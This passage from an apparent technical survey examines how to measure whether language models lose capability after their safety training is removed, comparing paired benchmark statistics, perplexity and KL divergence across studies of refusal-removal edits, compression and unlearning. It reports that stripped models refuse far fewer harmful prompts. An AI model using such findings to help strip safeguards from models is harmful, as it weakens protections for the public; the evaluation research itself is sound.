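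The changes sometimes came with worse writing. Two compressed versions of Llama-2 70B stayed within 1% of the original on MMLU but scored about 0.4 points lower on MT-Bench. Dutta and colleagues read the answers and found more mistakes. They also found more rambling and missed instructions, particularly in the more heavily compressed version. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective and that changed answers are a warning that may not lead to a visible loss in use.

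Singh later found the same pattern on a larger scale. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 MMLU questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Averaging over several benchmarks can also hide a loss, since small gains on four tests can offset a large fall on a fifth.

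Kübler and colleagues object that answers also change when nobody has altered the model. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together, and this can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compression in a small decision model, therefore reruns the uncompressed model to count how many answers change without compression. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from one model, where any apparent difference must be noise. Such checks matter even more when answers are sampled randomly. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

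The same check would work for stripped models. If two runs of the original model disagree on 4% of questions, and the original and stripped models disagree on 10%, only the extra 6 percentage points are evidence that the edit changed anything.

### Counting losses and gains after further training

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, applied this kind of count to ordinary further training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or reason at length. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they recorded whether the model was right before and after the training, and they reported losses and gains separately. Like Dutta and colleagues, they did not study models whose safety training had been removed, so their results show that losses and gains can cancel out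 in an average, but not how much models lose when safety training is removed.

Their method also corrects for lucky guesses. It assumes that a model either knows an answer or chooses evenly among *k* options. If accuracy is *a*, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). At 70% accuracy with four options, that is 10%, leaving 60% that the model actually knows. The method then estimates how many right answers would turn wrong by chance:

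losses expected from luck = (1 − *a* before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a* after)

With accuracy at 70% both times, this is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3% of all questions. If the model lost 50 of 1,000 questions, subtracting the 30 losses expected from luck would leave an estimated 20 real losses. The expected number of lucky gains here is also 30, so the correction would reduce the 50 gains to 20 as well.

The correction is less reliable for a lightly edited model. It assumes that guesses before and after the edit are independent, but a model stripped of its safety training keeps most of its original weights and may repeat its original guesses. If it does, none of the changes are due to luck, and the correction would remove 30 real losses. If the model guessed afresh on the same 400 questions it didn't know, luck would turn about 75 right answers wrong, and the correction would remove too few. Reporting the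 raw counts as well avoids relying on either assumption.

The table gives some of the overall results after the correction, as percentages of questions.

| Model after further training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 32B, reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| s1.1 32B, a small set of reasoning examples | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction tuning | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| OpenMath2 8B, extensive training on mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |

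INTELLECT-2 and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 both show a net change of less than a point, but Qwen2.5 lost about six times as much. Its total combines a net gain in mathematics, where it lost 6.2% and gained 17.8%, with a net loss in a group of general knowledge and question-answering tasks, where it lost 23.4% and gained 5.1%. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, since the model was given solved examples before tuning but not after. Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may still have knowledge that was counted as lost because the test didn't bring it out.

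Rerunning the original model on a benchmark can turn some of its correct answers wrong. If the stripped model got only a few more of them wrong than the rerun did, that would be much stronger evidence that it kept the original's abilities than a matching average. Anyone could count these losses if researchers published each model's answer to every question.

### Variation between repeated edits

All the error calculations so far concern one original and one stripped model, which is enough for a claim about a particular set of released weights. A claim that a *method* of removing safety training preserves ability also covers other models the method could produce. Two runs of the same method can give different results, perhaps because they use different example prompts or a different random order of training data.

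Singh applied two compression methods five times each, changing only the sample of text used to adjust the compressed weights. In five of eight combinations of model and test, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Nguyen and colleagues made ten random edits to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, and their measure of how well the model recognised words that someone else had supplied ranged from 6.0 to 15.8 points. They did not repeat their refusal-removing edits in the same way, so the result indicates only that similar-looking edits can have different effects.

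This variation adds to the error from sampling questions. If a tester makes *R* stripped models by the same method and gives them all the same questions, then approximately

variance of the average loss = variance from questions + variance between edits / *R*

Suppose the standard error from sampling questions is one point, as in the paired example, and the true loss varies between edits with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With a single edit, the total standard error is √(1² + 1.5²), or about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval on the method's average loss is about ±3.5 points. Using all 14,000 MMLU questions would reduce the standard error only to about 1.5 points, because extra questions give no information about other edits. Making five edits and testing each on the original 1,000 questions would reduce it to about 1.2 points.

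The average may not be the right measure for a developer deciding whether to release weights, since a malicious user could make several stripped models and keep the best. But the highest of several scores is partly luck. If five stripped models were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest score would typically overstate that model's ability by about a point. The tester would have to run the chosen model on new questions to find out how much ability it had kept.

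## Perplexity and KL divergence as substitutes for capability tests

Young (2025) estimates in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* that a full set of benchmarks takes four to six hours on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, testing 100 candidate edits would take 400 to 600 hours, so people who make stripped models often rely on perplexity or KL divergence instead. Both come straight from the model's probabilities, so nobody has to write questions, extract answers or mark them.

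### What the two numbers measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a fixed text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given all the tokens before it) )

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among five tokens.

KL divergence compares two models' predictions at the same point in a text:

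KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × ln( *P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*) )

The sum is over every possible next token, where *P* is usually the original model's probabilities and *Q* the stripped model's. KL divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions and has no upper limit.

KL divergence can be large even if the stripped model's answers are no worse. Suppose the original model starts an answer with "Here" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the stripped model does the reverse. The KL divergence is 1.76, but the rest of the answer may be just as good. The result can also depend on which model is *P*. If one model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the other gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence is 1.61 in one direction and 0.64 in the other.

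### Scoring a text the model did not write

Testers normally calculate perplexity by teacher forcing. They give the model the start of a finished text and record the probability it assigns to the next token. They then supply the real next token, whatever the model would have chosen, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

If a solution contains 14 × 6 = 84 and the stripped model would have written 74, perplexity rises a little at that token. The model then predicts the following steps from 84, whereas it would have continued from 74 if it were writing the solution itself. Teacher forcing also makes it hard to detect a model that gets stuck repeating itself, as one edited version of GPT-OSS-20B did, because the model predicts each token from the supplied text instead of its own output.

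A worked example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a solution is 500 tokens long, and five of those tokens, such as the results of multiplications, decide whether it is right. The original model gives each of the five a probability of 0.9 and the stripped model gives each 0.3, while the two models agree on the other 495. The change in perplexity is

exp( 5 × ln(0.9/0.3) / 500 ) = 1.011

or a rise of about 1.1%, for example from 5.00 to 5.06. The chance that the model will itself produce all five tokens falls from 0.9⁵, which is 59%, to 0.3⁵, which is 0.24%. The stripped model's accuracy would not necessarily be that low, since it might reach the right answer by another route, but it has clearly become much worse at this solution.

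Perplexity can also rise more from a harmless change than from a damaging one. Suppose the five decisive tokens keep their probabilities, but the probabilities of 100 filler words fall from 0.5 to 0.4 because the stripped model prefers slightly different phrasing. Perplexity rises by about 4.6%, four times as much as in the previous example, even though the model is still as good at the problem as it was before.

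### The first token and the whole answer

The KL divergence reported for models without their safety training often covers only the first token of each answer. Measuring it takes very little compute, because each model makes only one prediction per prompt. But the first token mostly reflects how a model tends to begin. The divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the divergences at every position, averaged over the answers the original model would write. In an answer of several hundred tokens, the first-token measurement leaves out all but one of those positions.

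Young's 2026 study measured both kinds of divergence. For the whole answer, the original model first answered 350 harmless prompts, always choosing its most likely token. Both models then scored those answers by teacher forcing:

whole-answer divergence = average over tokens of ( ln *p* original − ln *p* stripped )

This measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' perplexities on the original's answers. It ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 across the 42 main models, and a value of 0.279 means that the modified model's perplexity was about 32% higher than the original's. The measure covers all of each answer, but it isn't exactly a KL divergence, which would require answers sampled at random from the original.

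For 56 modified models made from ten originals, Young compared both measures with the average change on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the models that diverged more always lost more, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was −0.03 for first-token KL divergence (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24) and −0.48 for whole-answer divergence (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24).

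The near-zero figure is less damning than it looks, because the search that produced these models accepted only edits with a first-token KL divergence of 0.1 or less. Restricting a variable to a narrow range weakens its correlation with anything else, in the same way that height would hardly predict success among basketball players who are all within a centimetre of each other. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, and selection reduces the spread of KL values to a fraction *k* of what it was, a correlation of *r* becomes

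*r* × *k* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

With *r* = −0.7 and *k* = 0.2, the result is −0.19, which is inside Young's interval. Young's finding is therefore compatible with a strong relationship over a wide range of KL values.

The range of KL values here was certainly narrow. Young's counts of the refusals left at several KL limits imply that 34 of the 42 main models had values between 0.05 and 0.1. In the 2025 comparison, which had no such limit, the values for eight models ran from 0.043 to 1.646. The models were not selected for their whole-answer divergence, which varied about 70-fold, so selection may explain some of the difference between the two correlations.

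The two largest losses, of 21.4 and 8.1 points averaged over the five benchmarks, were both in models that met the limit of 0.1. A model can therefore have a first-token KL divergence below 0.1 and still be severely damaged, whatever the correlation might be over a wider range. Both losses came from a stronger version of one of the edits. In both cases the whole-answer divergence was larger than for the ordinary version of the same edit, so that measure at least was higher where the damage was greater.

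A low first-token value from an automated search is also suspect because the search is meant to keep that value low on a particular set of 100 harmless prompts. The edit may therefore suit those prompts better than others. Young's correlation uses values from the same prompts.

The whole-answer measure has limits too, since a correlation of −0.48 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings. The interval is probably too narrow, because models made from the same original are not fully independent. Among three models made by the same method, the one with the smallest divergence lost the most. A version of Gemma-4-31B had the largest divergence of the 42, 0.279, and lost 2.2 points on average. A version of OLMo-2-32B lost 4.2 points with a divergence of 0.055, and a version of Gemma-2-27B gained 0.2 points with a divergence of 0.161.

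Some of the divergence comes from changes that don't reduce capability. The 350 prompts included many that look harmful but aren't, and the original models wrongly refused some of them. When a stripped model gives those refusals a lower probability, the divergence rises because the edit has worked. For one small model, storing some of the weights at lower precision also changed the probabilities, independently of the edit.

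### How different papers read the numbers

There is no agreed scale for a "small" divergence. Young (2025) calls first-token values below 0.1 excellent preservation and says values above 1.0 suggest a significant shift, but does not derive either threshold. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, proposes a more selective edit and describes its average KL divergence of about 0.025 as minimal drift. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, removed the safety training from three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, and found values of 1.51, 1.57 and 1.39. They present these as "a further quantitative signal of capability preservation".

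| Study | Text | Predictions compared | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, 2025 | 100 harmless instructions | first token of the answer | from original to stripped |
| Cristofano | passages from Wikipedia articles | one next token per passage | from stripped to original |
| Carleo and colleagues | a held-out set of prompts | the models' "output distributions" | not given with the values |

On Young's scale, the values of 1.39 to 1.57 would be significant shifts. But Carleo and colleagues' description of these values doesn't specify the token position or the direction of the KL divergence, so the two papers may not have measured the same thing. The same check also measured refusals on harmful prompts. If those prompts were also used to compute the KL divergence, a high value would be the intended result, because an original model that nearly always starts with a refusal and a stripped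 model that rarely does will diverge by 1.5 or more without any loss of skill.

Even so, the argument from these values is weak. Carleo and colleagues conclude from the similarity of the three values that the edit disturbed each size of model about equally. That is reasonable, but all three models could still be badly damaged. Their stronger evidence is that more than 93% of the stripped models' answers contained valid Python, which rules out a complete collapse.

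The comparison is fairer for their smallest model, because the original rarely refused. The task was to add a specified security flaw to safe code, to help train programs that detect such flaws. After the safety training was removed, the success rate fell from 31.7% to 25.0% on one set of samples and from 50.0% to 48.0% on another. The first set had only 20 samples, and the stripped model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, so neither change is clear evidence of a loss. If the divergence of 1.51 was computed as Young computes it, the model is well above the 1.0 threshold but shows no obvious damage on this task. The same comparison isn't possible for the largest model, because the original refused every request.

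Young's own 2025 results do not support the thresholds well either. Only three models had both a KL value for the automated edit and benchmark scores for the original:

| Model | First-token KL | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.043 | 49.4 → 49.0 | 44.6 → 40.1 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.248 | 68.0 → 66.5 | 70.9 → 52.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.317 | 59.7 → 59.5 | 48.5 → 48.4 |

DeepSeek 7B had the lowest KL divergence, and Young describes its abilities as excellently preserved, but it lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, a tenth of its score. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the loss is 0.7 to 8.2 points. Mistral 7B had seven times the divergence and lost almost nothing, while Yi-1.5 9B had a slightly lower divergence than Mistral and lost 18.8 points. The grading required a strict answer format, so formatting changes may account for part of these losses. Three models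 are too few to establish a trend, but they show that 0.1 is not a safe limit. The paper gives no benchmark results for the two models with divergences above 1.0, so the upper threshold is untested.

### Inferring mathematics and programming from perplexity

Cristofano goes further than most by using perplexity as the evidence that a model can still do mathematics and write programs after its safety training is edited out. The paper reports teacher-forced perplexity for five models on 1,000 examples each from GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but does not have the models solve the problems. The edit raised perplexity on GSM8K by at most 0.044 and lowered it on MBPP for all five models.

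The argument for using perplexity instead of accuracy is that perplexity would reveal damage before any answer changed from right to wrong. That is an advantage over letter-scored MMLU. But perplexity averages over every word of the reference solution, and the finer measurement helps only if that average reflects the capability being tested.

The largest rise in perplexity on GSM8K, from 5.83 to 5.88, is 0.75%. If a problem and its solution together come to 200 tokens, a fall in the probability of one token in each from 0.9 to 0.2 would produce a rise of that size. If that token is the result of a calculation, the model has become much worse at the test. But small changes spread over ordinary words, which wouldn't matter, could produce the same rise, so perplexity alone can't be used to tell which has happened.

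The unedited models' scores give good reason to doubt that perplexity measures capability. The three Qwen3-VL models, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, had perplexities of 5.83, 7.03 and 6.75 on GSM8K, and 9.26, 13.80 and 12.17 on MBPP. By this measure, the smallest model is the best of the three at both mathematics and programming, which would be very surprising. A more likely explanation is that further training has taught these models to write solutions in their own style, and the larger two assign lower probability to the wording of the reference solutions. An edit that moves a model away from its chat style could then lower perplexity without making it any better at mathematics. This may be why Ministral-3B's perplexity on GSM8K fell from 16.9 to 16.1.

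Perplexity and KL divergence can also differ on which model was damaged more. A simple edit to remove safety training raised Qwen3-VL-2B's perplexity on the Wikipedia passages by 22%, with a first-token KL divergence of 0.62. The same kind of edit raised Qwen3-VL-4B's perplexity by only 7%, but with a KL divergence of 2.09. The 4B model therefore looks less damaged than the 2B by perplexity but more damaged by KL divergence.

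Nearly every measure changed much less under Cristofano's more selective edit than under the simple one. This is decent evidence that the selective edit disturbed the models less, but we can infer little from it about how many problems they can still solve. Cristofano concedes that these measures "do not substitute for comprehensive downstream behavioral evaluation".

### Earlier evidence from unlearning

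Research on unlearning had already found cases where perplexity and capability tests gave different results. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, usually because that knowledge is dangerous. It has a different aim from removing refusal and may cause a different kind of damage, but the measurement problem is the same. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) measured perplexity on ordinary web text, MMLU and MT-Bench for the same edited versions of two chat models, Zephyr 7B and Llama-3 8B.

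They used two methods. LLMU trains the model to assign low probability to the unwanted text, and RMU pushes the model's internal activations for that text towards random values. There were two sets of unwanted text, one on general biology and one on dangerous biology and cybersecurity. The table gives MMLU scores, in per cent, for three of the edited versions of Llama-3 8B. The scores for general biology leave out the biology subjects, where the edit was meant to lower performance.

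| Edited version | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| LLMU, general biology | 13.6 → 2,870 | 64.1 → 60.7 |
| RMU, general biology | 13.6 → 38.6 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| LLMU, dangerous knowledge | 13.6 → 25.7 | 65.1 → 51.2 |

Perplexity and MMLU rank these models in opposite orders. The version whose perplexity rose 211-fold lost 3.4 points on MMLU, and the one whose perplexity nearly doubled lost 13.9. The second model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.07 to 5.17, so its loss was not limited to multiple-choice questions.

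In a more extreme case, the perplexity of an edited version of Zephyr rose from 7.90 to about 2.1 billion. Yet Doshi and Cooper Stickland had tuned the training until the model scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench, so it could still answer questions and hold a passable conversation.

Part of the reason is probably that LLMU lowers the probability of running text from articles, and the perplexity test also used running text. Perplexity is also very sensitive to tokens to which a model assigns almost no probability. In a 500-token text, a single token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 10⁻³⁰ raises perplexity by 15%, far more than the five decisive tokens did in the earlier example. A model may assign extremely low probabilities to some continuations of a web article that seldom come up when it answers a question.

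The measures sometimes agreed. When used to unlearn dangerous knowledge in Llama-3 8B, LLMU led to higher perplexity than RMU and worse scores on MMLU and MT-Bench. The only edited model without a noticeable fall on either test, a version of Zephyr made with RMU, also had the smallest rise in perplexity, from 7.90 to 8.49. Perplexity gave some indication of damage, but it was a poor guide to how much ability each model had lost.

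### Cheap detection of gross damage

Perplexity and KL divergence are most useful for finding models that an edit has obviously broken. They take little compute, so testers can repeat them on many kinds of text. If perplexity on ordinary prose rises by a fifth, as it did after the simple edit to Qwen3-VL-2B, the cause may be harmless, but the tester has good reason to read some of the model's output before spending hours on benchmarks.

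A limit on the change in perplexity should depend on the model's original perplexity. Carleo and colleagues accepted a model with its safety training removed only if its perplexity on harmless prompts stayed within 0.5 of the original's. That permits a rise of 2.5% for a model that starts at 20 but 10% for one that starts at 5, which is enough for each of 43 tokens in a 500-token solution to lose two-thirds of its probability. A percentage limit would at least allow both models the same relative change.

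The choice of tokens matters more than the limit. Over the full 500 tokens of the worked example, perplexity rises by 1.1%, but over the five decisive tokens alone it triples, from 1.11 to 3.33. A tester who knows where the numerical results or the final answer appear can therefore get a much more sensitive check by using only the probabilities of those tokens. This check would still use teacher forcing, so it would show whether the model can take the right step after a correct beginning. The tester would have to let the model write the solution to find out whether it gets that far on its own. Young's 2026 study recommends that audits include both a whole-answer divergence and capability tests.

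## Instruction following and code

Some tests have a model write a whole answer, which a program scores without a human or second model as judge. The program either checks the answer against instructions it can verify or runs the code the model wrote. These tests are closer than multiple choice to what people use models for, but small mistakes are more likely to lower the score.

### Instructions that a program can check

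IFEval, the test presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), has about 500 prompts. Each prompt contains one to three instructions drawn from 25 types, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The instructions include writing exactly four paragraphs, staying between 100 and 150 words, and answering in JSON, a format for structured data.

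Suppose a prompt asks for a four-paragraph bakery advertisement of 100 to 150 words that uses "delicious" at least three times. The model writes 130 words and uses "delicious" four times, but in only three paragraphs. The instruction-level score counts two of the three instructions as met, while the prompt-level score counts the response as a failure because it requires every instruction to be met.

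Prompt-level scoring magnifies small losses. If a model meets each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will fully satisfy 85.7% of prompts with three instructions. If its success rate on single instructions falls three points to 92%, the share of prompts it fully satisfies falls nearly eight points to 77.9%.

Testers can also mark either score strictly or loosely. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a response that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" and continues with valid JSON. This response fails strict marking but passes loose marking. If a stripped model's strict score fell while its loose score held, the likely cause would be extra text around its answers.

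Adding a friendly sentence before the answer would be harmless in most tests, but IFEval prompts often ask for a specific layout. Software that parses JSON may fail if the output starts with such a sentence, so the strict score is the relevant one for that use. But if a clearer prompt would make the model leave the sentence out, the model has not lost an ability.

IFEval's scores don't measure writing quality. An incoherent advertisement would pass if it had the right number of words and paragraphs. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a stricter version that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many instructions it follows. Without such a rule, removing a model's safety training could make its writing much worse with little effect on its score.

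### Code that has to run

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems. Each problem describes a function for the model to write, and the benchmark tests the model's code on prepared inputs. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes every test.

Suppose a function should return all the numbers in a list that are at least as large as some threshold. If the model writes "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", the function leaves out any number equal to the threshold. If even one test includes such a number, the model fails the whole problem. It also fails if it misspells a variable name or leaves out a bracket.

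Mistakes are less likely to lower a model's score on a multiple-choice test than on a coding test. In Nguyen and colleagues' MMLU check, for example, an edit could lower the score only by changing the single letter the model gave as its answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first has more chances to make a mistake, but it may notice the mistake, or its result may still be closest to the right option. A model can also guess the right option, but a guessed program will almost never pass.

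Under all-or-nothing marking, a program with one missing bracket scores the same as nonsense. A lower pass@1 therefore shows that more first drafts fail, but not how badly. A user who can run the code, send back the error message and ask for a correction may lose much less than the score suggests.

Checks that don't run the code against tests are weaker evidence. Carleo and colleagues checked whether their stripped programming models produced code that had valid syntax, compiled, and kept the structure of the file they had supplied. The function with the wrong comparison would pass all three checks. They had no tests of what the programs did, so they claim only "structural preservation".

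Scores on such checks can also reflect compliance rather than skill. On one set of requests, the largest original model scored 0% for valid syntax and the version without safety training scored 95%. Carleo and colleagues point out that this was only because the original had refused and written no code.

### Ten models and 42 modified versions

The divergence correlations in the previous section come from Young's 2026 study, which used harmless tasks, including instruction following and code. Young started with ten original models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families. Eight have between 22 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two have 4 and 7 billion. Young made four modified versions of each larger model and five of each smaller one, 42 in total.

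Young ran all the models on the same five tests, using each model's normal chat format and always selecting the most likely next token. Young switched off the separate reasoning mode that some models have, and used the full IFEval, HumanEval and MBPP test sets and fixed samples of the other two.

| Test | Items | Solved examples in the prompt | Output limit, tokens | An item counts as right if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
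| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 5, with reasoning | 2,048 | the final choice is correct |
| GSM8K | 500 | 5 | 512 | the final number is correct |
| IFEval | 541 | 0 | 1,280 | it meets every instruction, strictly marked |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0 | 1,024 | the first program passes |
| MBPP | 500 | 3 | 1,024 | the first program passes |

Most of the losses were small. Each version's average change over the five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. The next table breaks these changes down by test, with averages calculated from Young's scores for all 42 versions.

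| Test | Average change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | −4.7 | +2.5 |
| GSM8K | −0.2 | −4.0 | +1.2 |
| IFEval | −0.2 | −3.7 | +2.2 |
| HumanEval | −0.3 | −6.7 | +4.9 |
| MBPP | −1.3 | −13.2 | +1.6 |

Instruction following held up well on average, but scores on MBPP, a code test, fell in 32 of the 42 versions and rose in only seven. Across all five tests, nine of the 210 comparisons with an original model show a fall of four points or more, and seven of those nine are on the two code tests.

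The losses were also uneven within a single model. The next table gives percentage scores for two of the 42 versions and for one of four additional control versions that Young made with an altered form of one edit. The middle column shows the version of Gemma-4-31B that refused the fewest harmful prompts (0.6%).

| Test | OLMo-2-32B, one version | Gemma-4-31B, version that refused least | Gemma-4-31B, control version |
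|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 52.6 → 52.3 | 85.6 → 85.2 | 85.6 → 75.9 |
| GSM8K | 88.8 → 88.6 | 96.6 → 97.0 | changed by less than 1 point |
| IFEval | 84.3 → 80.6 | 91.5 → 91.5 | 91.5 → 81.1 |
| HumanEval | 61.0 → 57.3 | 92.7 → 86.0 | 92.7 → 39.6 |
| MBPP | 44.0 → 30.8 | 71.4 → 67.2 | 71.4 → 37.8 |

The OLMo-2-32B version has the largest average loss of the 42, at 4.2 points, but its losses differ widely between benchmarks. It lost almost nothing on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K but 13.2 points on MBPP, which is 30% of the original model's score. Testing only knowledge and school mathematics would have missed this loss. The models could write out their working before choosing an option on MMLU-Pro, so a lack of room to reason cannot explain why those scores barely changed.

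The control version of Gemma-4-31B is a more extreme case. It lost 53.0 points on HumanEval and 33.6 on MBPP, while Young's average for the five tests implies that GSM8K changed by less than a point. In a 2025 comparison that tested capability with MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, Young had described GSM8K as particularly sensitive to damage because a small disturbance early in the working can spread to the final answer. For this model it was the least sensitive of the five tests. School mathematics may be too easy for a model that starts at 96.6%, although HumanEval was nearly as easy for it, with a starting score of 92.7%.

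Code scores did not always fall the most. One version of Mistral-Small-2409 lost 4.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 4.0 on GSM8K and 4.6 on MBPP, and gained 2.2 on IFEval. None of the five versions of Qwen2.5-7B lost points on MBPP. The results support testing several abilities separately, but not a general rule that removing refusal harms programming first.

### Which differences are larger than chance

Young treats differences of one or two points as noise, noting that the standard error of a single score runs from 0.7 to 3.9 points. The same threshold does not suit all five tests, because HumanEval has so few problems that each is worth 0.6 points, compared with 0.1 for a question in the MMLU-Pro sample.

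The paired method gives a better threshold for each test, but it requires the number of answers that changed between right and wrong, which Young's score tables do not include. If 10% changed and the models were equally able, 95% of differences would lie within these ranges:

- 2.0 points either way on MMLU-Pro;
- 2.7 on IFEval;
- 2.8 on GSM8K and MBPP;
- 4.8 on HumanEval.

By this standard, 15 of the 210 differences are larger than expected. Chance alone would produce about ten, so the count by itself is weak evidence of damage. But 13 of the 15 are falls, and chance would produce about as many rises as falls, so some of the losses are probably real.

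On MBPP, the original OLMo-2-32B solved 220 of the 500 problems and the modified version solved 154, a fall of 13.2 points that is far too large to attribute to chance. Even if they had answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the loss would run from about 7 to 19 points. The original's score doesn't seem to have been unusually high by chance, because another modified version also solved 220. The control version of Gemma-4-31B solved 87 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems, which is also far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

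The same OLMo-2-32B version's other losses are less certain. Its fall of 3.7 points on HumanEval amounts to six problems and could easily be chance. The same fall on IFEval amounts to 20 prompts, which is borderline. All four versions of this original did worse on IFEval, by 1.1 to 3.7 points, but this is weaker evidence than four independent comparisons would be, because Young compared them all with a single run of the original. If that run's score of 84.3% was high by chance, all four would appear to have lost ability.

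By contrast, all four modified versions of Olmo-3.1-32B, a later model from the same family, scored higher than the original on HumanEval, by between 1.2 and 4.9 points. The original's score of 87.2% was probably a little low by chance, since removing refusal is unlikely to have improved the model's coding in all four versions.

The smaller losses in Gemma-4-31B call for similar caution. All four main versions scored lower than the original on both code tests, including one in which the edit failed to remove refusal. That version refused 90.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 89.3% for the original, but still scored 2.4 points lower on HumanEval and 2.2 points lower on MBPP. Losses of about that size in the other versions may come from a lucky original score or from changing the weights at all, rather than from removing refusal.

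### Failed programs or failed extraction

Before the marking software can run a program, it has to find the program in the model's answer. If a modified model lays out its answer differently, correct code may fail. A program may also fail because the model reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before finishing it.

Young's score tables do not separate these failures from programs that ran but gave the wrong result. The appendix describes a repair to the software that extracts MBPP answers, but this does not explain the losses that remained afterwards. It is therefore unclear how much of the 13.2-point fall is strictly a capability loss.

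The cause may be specific to MBPP. The OLMo-2-32B version lost 30% of its original score there but only 6% on HumanEval, although both tests ask for short Python functions. If its programming had become 30% worse overall, it should have lost about 18 points on HumanEval instead of 3.7. Young's prompts include three solved examples for MBPP and none for HumanEval, so the edit may have changed how the model responds to examples. It is also possible that the damage affected only harder problems, since the original model already scored lower on MBPP.

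The control version of Gemma-4-31B lost heavily on both code tests and about ten points each on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, so a fault in one extractor could not account for all its losses. The layout of its answers may still have contributed, since the only score that held steady was on GSM8K, where Young used a more flexible way of finding the final answer.

The saved answers could show why the scores fell, and Young kept some of them, since the study recalculated earlier MBPP scores from its logs. A reader could sort the failures into answers where the software found no code, programs cut off by the limit, programs that would not run, and programs that ran but gave wrong results. The model would have become a worse programmer if most of the additional failures were complete programs with real errors, but much of the loss would be an artefact of the marking if many answers marked wrong contained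 correct functions.

### How far the results extend

Each benchmark score for the 42 versions comes from one edit and one answer per question. Young repeated the editing with a different random seed only for the two small originals, making ten more models, but the benchmark tables cover only the first 42. Refusal rates on harmful prompts differed between runs by a median of 9.4 points, and in one case by 25.2. The large MBPP loss was measured on only one set of weights, so it may not recur if the edit is repeated.

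Switching off the reasoning mode made the models easier to compare, but it also kept the study from showing whether the edits damaged long reasoning. The results from the four edited reasoning models suggest they might have. None of the five tests involves tools either. A model that could run its own code and read the error messages might correct many of the mistakes that make it fail problems in these tests, or it might make new mistakes over a longer task.

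Not all 42 versions had lost most of their refusals. On average, they still refused 31.5% of harmful prompts, according to the automatic judge, compared with 80.2% for the original models. The search had also accepted only edits that changed the first token of harmless answers very little. The average losses may be small partly because many of the edits were limited.

However, more complete removal does not necessarily lower test scores more. Young also tested eight stripped models published by others, and four of them refused less than any of the main versions made from the same original. Each of these four lost less than one point on average over the five tests.

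## Long answers, long conversations and other languages

Young's five capability tests each give the model a single request in English and limit its answer to 2,048 tokens. People also use chat models to write long reports, to work out what they want over several messages, and to do both in other languages. MT-Bench, the usual test of conversation, adds only one follow-up message.

### How MT-Bench arrives at a score

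In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, information extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has a follow-up. One question is to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up is to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Another is to find f(2) when f(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14, and its follow-up is to find an *x* that makes f(*x*) zero. Since f(2) is zero, a model that answers the first question correctly already has the answer to the second.

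The model answers the opening question, then the follow-up, with the earlier exchange still in its context. A grading model, originally GPT-4, marks each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the 160 marks.

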